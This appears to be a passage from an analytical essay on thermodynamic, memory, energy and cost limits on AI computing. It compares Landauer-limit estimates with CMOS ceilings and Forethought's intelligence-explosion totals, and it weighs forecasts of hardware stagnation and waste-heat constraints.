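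The running total still needs a register that starts at zero. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) prove that, in the simplest case, a reversible XOR can copy any number of unknown bits into blank memory while releasing as little heat as one likes. They add that blank memory is a resource, since a machine that reuses it must dissipate kT ln 2 to blank each bit again. If this energy is left out, the calculated efficiency can be unlimited.

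For example, a machine might add up 4,096 products of 8-bit integers in a 32-bit register, which is wide enough to hold every total exactly. Clearing the register at the end erases 32 bits for 8,192 operations, or 0.004 bits per operation. The limit is then about 9 × 10²² operations per joule, some 3,000 times Forethought's figure, and a longer sum would raise it further. Ordinary floating-point addition, by contrast, discards bits at every step because it rounds the total.

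*Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* proposes a machine that multiplies numbers by letting two beams of light interfere, which is a reversible process, and adds up the results with a detector. In simulations of image-recognition networks, the light needed per multiply-accumulate was between 5 × 10⁻²⁰ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The lower figure is well under the paper's estimate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules for a digital multiplier with 1,000 gates at the Landauer limit. The simulated figures count only the energy of the light, and the machine had not been built.

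### Where the two estimates part

Ho and colleagues' efficiency ceiling corresponds to 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per 8-bit operation, about 30,000 times the 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules needed to erase ten bits at the Landauer limit.

| Source of the difference | Ho and colleagues | Forethought | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchings or erasures per 8-bit operation | 1,200 | 10 | 120 |
| Energy for each | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 60 |
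| Wires, and the effect of averaging over wide ranges | included | none | 4 |

Part of the factor of 120 comes from surplus circuitry that a simpler chip could omit, and reversible logic accounts for the rest. The factor of 60 is the energy margin that keeps heat from flipping bits, and only hardware that recovers its signal energy can avoid dissipating it. So nearly all of the gap between two and six orders of magnitude depends on technology that has so far cut energy use by a factor of about 1.4 to 5 in measurements on working chips.

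The forum post *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* gives a third estimate. It calculates that a single transistor in a 2020 chip used 1,175 times the Landauer limit per switch, and concludes that three orders of magnitude of improvement remained. This counts switches instead of operations, and leaves out the energy used by wires and by switching that isn't arithmetic.

One commenter calculated that a games console doing 10¹³ operations per second on 200 watts uses about ten orders of magnitude more energy per operation than the limit, and doubted that one operation could erase a million bits. One operation erases far fewer, since a 32-bit multiplier has only about 1,000 to 6,000 gates. Most of the gap is energy that the console uses for wires, memory and control circuits, and for switching at energies far above the limit.

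### The energy of moving data

Ho and colleagues include only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, which they treat as representative of the whole chip. Forethought's count includes no wires. But a chip also has to bring numbers from memory, and Ho and colleagues list how much energy this took in recent hardware. The table converts their per-bit figures to energy per 16-bit number and compares them with the 150 femtojoules of an FP16 operation.

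| Moving one 16-bit number | Energy | Equivalent FP16 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Across a chip | about 10 picojoules | 64 |
| To or from DRAM | about 80 picojoules | 530 |
| To another chip | 16 to 160 picojoules | 110 to 1,070 |

A chip stays efficient only if it uses each number it fetches from memory many times. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) gives Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, enough to fetch 44 trillion 4-bit numbers per second. At its peak training rate, the chip does about 800 operations for each number it can fetch.

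At 5 picojoules per bit, memory traffic at full bandwidth would use about 880 watts. Ho and colleagues took the 5-picojoule figure from papers published in 2011 and 2014, and Rubin's memory probably uses less energy per bit. At that rate, memory would use about 25 femtojoules per 4-bit operation. Even if the arithmetic used no energy, the chip would perform 4 × 10¹³ operations per joule, only two to three times its present efficiency.

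Training can reuse numbers far more often than this, because it consists mainly of multiplying large matrices. A chip can hold a b-by-b block of the product in memory and, at each step, fetch b numbers from a column of the first matrix and b from the matching row of the second. With those 2b numbers it does b² multiplications and b² additions, or b operations per number fetched. The on-chip memory needed grows with the square of b.

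At Ho and colleagues' ceiling, a 4-bit operation takes 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, and fetching a 4-bit number from DRAM takes 94,000 times as much. To keep memory from using more energy than arithmetic, b would have to be at least 94,000. The block would then contain 8.8 billion running totals, which would take up more than 4 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Nvidia's Groq 3, a chip designed around fast on-chip memory, has about 0.5 gigabytes of it, according to Tom's Hardware.

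Generating text requires more memory access per operation. A model produces text one piece, or token, at a time, and uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition per token. Fetching a 4-bit weight takes 20 picojoules at the older DRAM figure, so memory alone would limit the chip to 10¹¹ operations per joule, at most 1/150 of Rubin's peak. Operators reduce the energy per operation by using each fetched weight to serve many users at once.

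This is why efficiency per token can change much faster than FLOP per joule. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin racks produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation in Nvidia's own tests on coding agents. Rubin's peak 4-bit rate is only 3.5 to 5 times its predecessor's, so most of the gain must come from better use of the hardware. Nvidia also claims 35 times the throughput per megawatt when Groq 3 chips generate the text instead of Rubin. Both figures come from the vendor and are for favourable workloads, and neither shows that the arithmetic itself has become 30 times more efficient.

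Memory can use far less energy. Storing a bit in a DRAM cell takes about 10 femtojoules, or 0.2% of the energy needed to access it, and most of the rest goes to the wires and circuits between the cell and the processor. Stacking memory on the processor shortens those wires, but the heat has to be able to escape. With the lowest voltage and capacitance in Ho and colleagues' ranges, sending a bit one centimetre would take 2 femtojoules, compared with about 600 for crossing a chip today. Even then, moving a 4-bit number that far would take as much energy as about 40 operations at the ceiling.

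Physics may also set a minimum energy for sending a bit. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay comparing brains with chips, argues that an ordinary wire loses about one Landauer unit of energy per bit in every segment about as long as an electron's wavelength. With segments of 1.5 nm, the loss would be 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per bit per micrometre, about a twentieth of the energy a wire stores per micrometre at 0.65 volts.

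The argument describes a typical wire and doesn't establish a limit. A micrometre of wire at the lowest values in Ho and colleagues' ranges would use 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per signal, a tenth of the supposed minimum. That is still 48 kT, so the wire could carry a fairly reliable bit. According to *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits*, von Neumann was credited with the view that transmitting a unit of information must dissipate energy, but physicists now reject it because moving a bit erases nothing.

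### Ceilings by assumption

The table gives all the limits at 8-bit precision and compares them with a Rubin chip, which performs about 9 × 10¹² operations per joule. The rows for irreversible gates use the 344-gate multiplier and ignore wires and memory. At 63 kT per gate, the circuit discards all the energy of a reliable signal each time a gate operates. At kT ln 2 per gate, it would have to recover nearly all of that energy and lose only what erasure requires.

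| Assumption | Energy per 8-bit operation | FLOP per joule | Compared with Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free arithmetic, but DRAM at 5 picojoules per bit and 800 operations per number fetched | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 times |
| CMOS (Ho and colleagues) | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ (2 × 10¹⁴ to 6 × 10¹⁵) | 130 times |
| Irreversible gates at 63 kT each | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1,200 times |
| Irreversible gates at kT ln 2 each | 10⁻¹⁸ J | 10¹⁸ | 110,000 times |
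| Reversible inner steps, inputs erased (Forethought) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million times |
| Reversible throughout, inputs kept, sums of 4,096 products | 1.1 × 10⁻²³ J | 9 × 10²² | 10 billion times, with no fixed maximum |

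## How much computing could be run in total, and does that bound AI forecasts?

The total computing an energy supply can support is the operations per joule multiplied by the number of joules. One large nuclear reactor produces roughly a gigawatt, which over a year comes to 10⁹ watts × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ joules.

### A gigawatt of chips for a year

At the H100's peak efficiency of 1.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule, a gigawatt-year of energy is enough for about 4.4 × 10²⁸ operations. At Ho and colleagues' efficiency ceiling for conventional chips, it is enough for about 9 × 10³⁰. At Forethought's 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, it is enough for about 10³⁶, but those are 8-bit operations on a machine that no one knows how to build.

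Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers rarely publish such figures, so larger runs may exist. A gigawatt-year of energy could power about 90 runs of that size at the H100's peak efficiency, and about 18,000 at the CMOS ceiling.

Real chips run below their peak speed. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* uses a rule of thumb of 10²¹ FP16 operations per month for each H100, which assumes 40% utilisation. A gigawatt could run 1.43 million H100s if nothing else needed power. Together they would do about 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, and would match the number used to train Grok 4 in 11 days.

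At Ho and colleagues' 2023 prices, those chips would cost $43 billion and their electricity less than $1 billion a year. If the chips last five years, the gigawatt-year costs over $9 billion before buildings and networking. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates of the cost of the most expensive training run to date, which has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

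The table extends the calculation to larger energy supplies. World electricity use averages about 3,500 gigawatts.

| Power, supplied for one year | H100 efficiency (FP16) | CMOS ceiling (FP16) | Forethought's figure (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 4.4 × 10²⁸ | 9 × 10³⁰ | 10³⁶ |
| All present electricity | 1.5 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³⁹ |
| 3,000 times present electricity | 5 × 10³⁵ | 10³⁸ | 10⁴³ |
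| The Sun's entire output | 1.7 × 10⁴⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 4 × 10⁵³ |

Energy is the constraint in every row, because Lloyd's bound on speed would let a single kilogram of matter compute faster than any of them.

### How much energy could AI use?

Forethought estimates how much the number of AI chips could grow by multiplying two factors. The first is AI's share of electricity. Forethought estimates that data centres use 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounts for 10% to 20% of that, so AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of all electricity. That share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. The second is the economy's total energy capture, which solar power on Earth could raise by a factor of about 3,000. The product is about 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to five orders of magnitude.

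The starting share is out of date. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, report Epoch's count of about 20 million AI chips in use in 2026. At one kilowatt each, they would draw 20 gigawatts, or about 0.6% of the world's electricity. Cooling and other equipment would raise that figure, while idle time and smaller chips would lower it. From there, AI's share could rise only 20 to 50 times before reaching the 10% to 30% that Forethought allows. The combined factor becomes 60,000 to 150,000, still about five orders of magnitude.

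The solar factor is more doubtful. If it refers to electricity, it means about 10¹⁶ watts. Sunlight at the ground averages around 185 watts per square metre, counting nights and clouds, so a panel with 20% efficiency yields 37 watts per square metre. Generating 10¹⁶ watts would therefore take nearly twice the Earth's land area. Panels on a tenth of the land would supply about 160 times as much electricity as is generated today, which would lower the combined factor to between 3,000 and 8,000.

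Forethought adds another nine orders of magnitude for capturing all the Sun's energy in space, presumably because the Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. This brings Forethought's total for energy to 14 orders of magnitude, which is if anything too low as a physical limit, because the Sun's output is about 2 × 10¹⁶ times what 20 million chips draw.

### How much could software improve?

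Better software lets a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations, which has the same effect as having more hardware. Forethought estimates how far this could go by comparing AI training with human learning. It assumes that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, or about 10¹⁵ per second for 30 years. It also assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, supposing that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 matches the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation in GPT-6 could be made as useful as one in a brain, training would need 100,000 times fewer operations.

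The brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought uses Davidson and Houlden's estimate that better data and algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. This brings the total to 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

No physical law supports this number, whereas the Landauer limit supports the one for chips. Estimates of the brain's computing rate differ by several orders of magnitude, and the 10²⁹ figure is 200 times the size of Grok 4's training run. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations already matched a person, the gap to human learning would be 2.7 orders of magnitude, and the total room for better software would be about 7 to 13 orders of magnitude.

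### Forethought's totals

Forethought aims to find how far an "intelligence explosion" could go, in which AI systems speed up the work that produces better AI systems. It distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or builds more chips with the help of robots. A software intelligence explosion would occur if software improvement alone could sustain rapid progress. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs more chip production as well.

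The numbers below are orders of magnitude of effective compute. The last column uses more cautious inputs, with software at the bottom of the revised range, chips that stop improving at the CMOS ceiling and solar panels on a tenth of the land.

| Kind of explosion | Sum | Forethought's total | Cautious total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | software | 12 | 7 |
| AI-technology | software + chip efficiency | 12 + 6 = 18 | 9 |
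| Full-stack, energy captured on Earth | the above + more chips | 18 + 5 = 23 | 12 |
| Full-stack, all the Sun's energy | the above + space-based solar | 23 + 9 = 32 | 21 |

Even the cautious estimate of the total for the Earth is a trillionfold increase, but Forethought notes that diminishing returns, regulation or other factors could slow progress long before computing reaches these limits.

### Could waste heat stop AI sooner?

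All the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's capacity to absorb heat will constrain AI in the coming decades more than data or capital. They regard solar and wind power as safe because these only redirect energy that the Earth already receives. Fossil and nuclear power release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel.

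In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) calculate that the world will reach 1.5 °C of warming in 6.5 years at the current rate of heating. They expect unrestrained growth in AI to shorten this to four or five years. They say that the world is 0.3 °C short of the threshold and that warming the climate system by one degree takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so the remaining warming would take 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, and dividing the remaining heat by this yearly gain gives the 6.5 years.

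The division is correct, but nearly all of that imbalance is sunlight trapped by greenhouse gases. Humanity's entire energy use, about 20 trillion watts, is 3% of it, and the 20 gigawatts used by AI chips are about one part in 35,000. To exhaust the margin in four or five years, AI would have to release an average of 200 to 430 trillion watts, 10 to 20 times humanity's current energy use. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main driver and that AI's heat is currently minor.

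The countdown also has problems that don't involve AI. It implies warming of 0.46 °C per decade, but the recent rate is about 0.25 °C, partly because the deep ocean also absorbs heat. It treats 1.5 °C as the point where the global ecosystem collapses, but climate risks increase gradually below and above that level, and no one has shown that collapse begins there.

Zhu and Zhu think AI could save more heat than it produces, and they don't conclude that it should stop growing. Their example is planning better routes for more than 40,000 large ships. They estimate the computing at tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours and the wasted fuel at tens of thousands of tonnes. Since a tonne of fuel oil holds about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, the energy saved would be about 10,000 times the energy used for computing. They also warn that people tend to use more of whatever becomes cheaper, which could cancel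 the gain.

Direct heat could still become a limit at a much larger scale. If the world were willing to add one watt of heat per square metre from nuclear or fossil power, about three-quarters of Earth's current energy imbalance, that would allow 510 trillion watts, or about 145 times current electricity generation. This would support 45 million training runs the size of Grok 4's every year at the H100's efficiency, or about 9 billion at the CMOS ceiling. Solar power would relax this limit but not remove it, because panels usually absorb more sunlight than the ground they cover.

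Moving the chips into orbit would keep their heat off the Earth but would require large radiators, since a spacecraft can shed heat only by radiation. At 300 K, a flat panel radiating from both sides would need an area of about 1.1 square kilometres per gigawatt.

### Are hardware gains nearly over?

The AI researcher Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, expects physics to stop progress much sooner. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argued that graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes the H100, stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. He attributes the later gains to one-time improvements: 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and faster memory. He expects the gains from better-designed racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

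He argues that steady improvement in any system takes exponentially growing resources. For years GPUs improved exponentially, so AI developers could get steady progress at roughly steady cost. Without better GPUs, the cost must grow exponentially, and he expects scaling to become physically infeasible within one or two years.

Much of Rubin's gain in efficiency over the H100 did come from lower precision, which supports part of this argument. Dettmers's point about memory is also strong. He says a designer could easily put 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations per second) on a chip but couldn't supply it with data, which fits the fact that fetching numbers from memory takes a lot of energy.

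But performance per dollar has kept rising, by about 49% a year since 2023, according to an August 2026 Epoch analysis that Heffernan cites in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. Heffernan doesn't give the numerical precision, so a shift to shorter number formats may explain some of the rise. He also cites a study that estimated that the energy efficiency of AI supercomputers improved by 34% a year.

Faster chips were also never the main source of growth in training compute. Heffernan cites Epoch's breakdown of the annual growth, which gives factors of 1.7 for more chips, 1.5 for longer runs and 1.4 for faster chips, so faster chips supplied about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If chips stopped getting faster, the other two factors would still multiply training compute by about 2.5 a year, at a higher cost.

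Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu pointed out that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic rate, and that running finished models often uses less than 10%. He also said that existing models were trained on older hardware and did not yet reflect the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 new chips. Together AI sells computing on such chips, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

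Using all the spare capacity Fu describes would raise utilisation from 20% to 100% and multiply useful training compute by five, which is about one year's growth at the recent pace. The two men debated the question on a podcast in January 2026. *The End of GPU Scaling?* (Turck, 2026) introduces the debate as a contest between the limits on moving data and the performance that developers have yet to use.

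Dettmers's one or two years run to the end of 2027, so the forecast is still open, but the evidence so far goes against a stall. Satariano and colleagues report that in May 2026 an AI system solved a mathematical problem that experts had failed to solve for 80 years. The newsletter thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, with a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Neither result shows how much of the progress came from more computing and how much from better methods.

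### What limits growth before physics does

Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4's 2025 training run, by about 2033 a single run at the H100's peak efficiency would need the world's entire present electricity supply for a year. Chips at the CMOS ceiling would delay this only to about 2036, because fivefold annual growth would use up their 200-fold efficiency gain in little more than three years. Forecasts that extend the trend further depend on much more electricity, less conventional chips or both.

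Total power demand raises the problem even earlier. The number of AI chips is doubling about every nine months, according to Satariano and colleagues, which would bring it to about 200 million by the end of 2028. Those chips would use nearly 6% of the present electricity supply at one kilowatt each, or 14% at the 2.5 kilowatts per chip of a Rubin data centre. If the doubling continued, AI chips would use the whole present supply by about 2032, even at one kilowatt each. By then, efficiency improving by 34% a year would have risen only about fivefold, far short of the CMOS ceiling.

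Manufacturers have also used up some of the advantages that made the recent expansion easy. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Before then, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI designs quickly. Further growth depends more on building new factories and expanding the supply of fast memory, which take years.

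One developer can increase its compute faster than the industry does by taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so it could gain at most a factor of seven to ten this way. The length of training runs is also limited, because a model that takes years to train is outdated by the time it is finished. Epoch AI expects that if runs stop getting longer, growth in compute could slow after 2027 unless developers use more chips.

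Cost may limit training compute before physical limits do. If training compute grows fivefold a year and performance per dollar grows 49% a year, spending on the largest run must rise about 3.4-fold each year. At that rate, if the largest run costs $500 million now, the largest run in five years would cost over $200 billion.

### Why fewer operations need not mean less capability

A limit on operations limits AI capability only for a given training method. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* predicts that progress will slow as chips approach the Landauer limit, unless researchers find better algorithms fast enough to make up for it. A reply cites an OpenAI study in which the computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 15 months.

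The human brain suggests that AI has much room to become more energy-efficient. A commenter on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* points out that a brain can reach very high intelligence on at most 3 megawatt-hours, about what 20 watts uses in 17 years. A gigawatt-year would supply that much energy to nearly 3 million brains.

If Forethought's estimate of 10²⁴ operations for human learning is right, present chips could already perform that many with a few thousand dollars of electricity. At 10¹³ low-precision operations per joule, they would use about 28 megawatt-hours, roughly nine times the brain's energy. Grok 4's training took 500 times as many operations. On these figures, most of the gap between AI training and human learning comes from methods and data, and there is no known physical limit on how far those can improve.

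Dettmers disputes that much room for improvement remains, because he thinks the transformer, the design behind current language models, is already close to physically optimal. But he also says smaller Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have reached leading performance with far fewer resources, which is hard to explain unless methods still matter.

His claim that steady progress takes exponential resources can also be compared with Forethought's totals. Forethought's assumption for GPT-6 implies that each GPT generation takes roughly 100 times as much effective compute as the one before. At that rate, software improvements of 12 orders of magnitude would be enough for about six more generations, and the cautious estimate of seven orders of magnitude would be enough for three or four.
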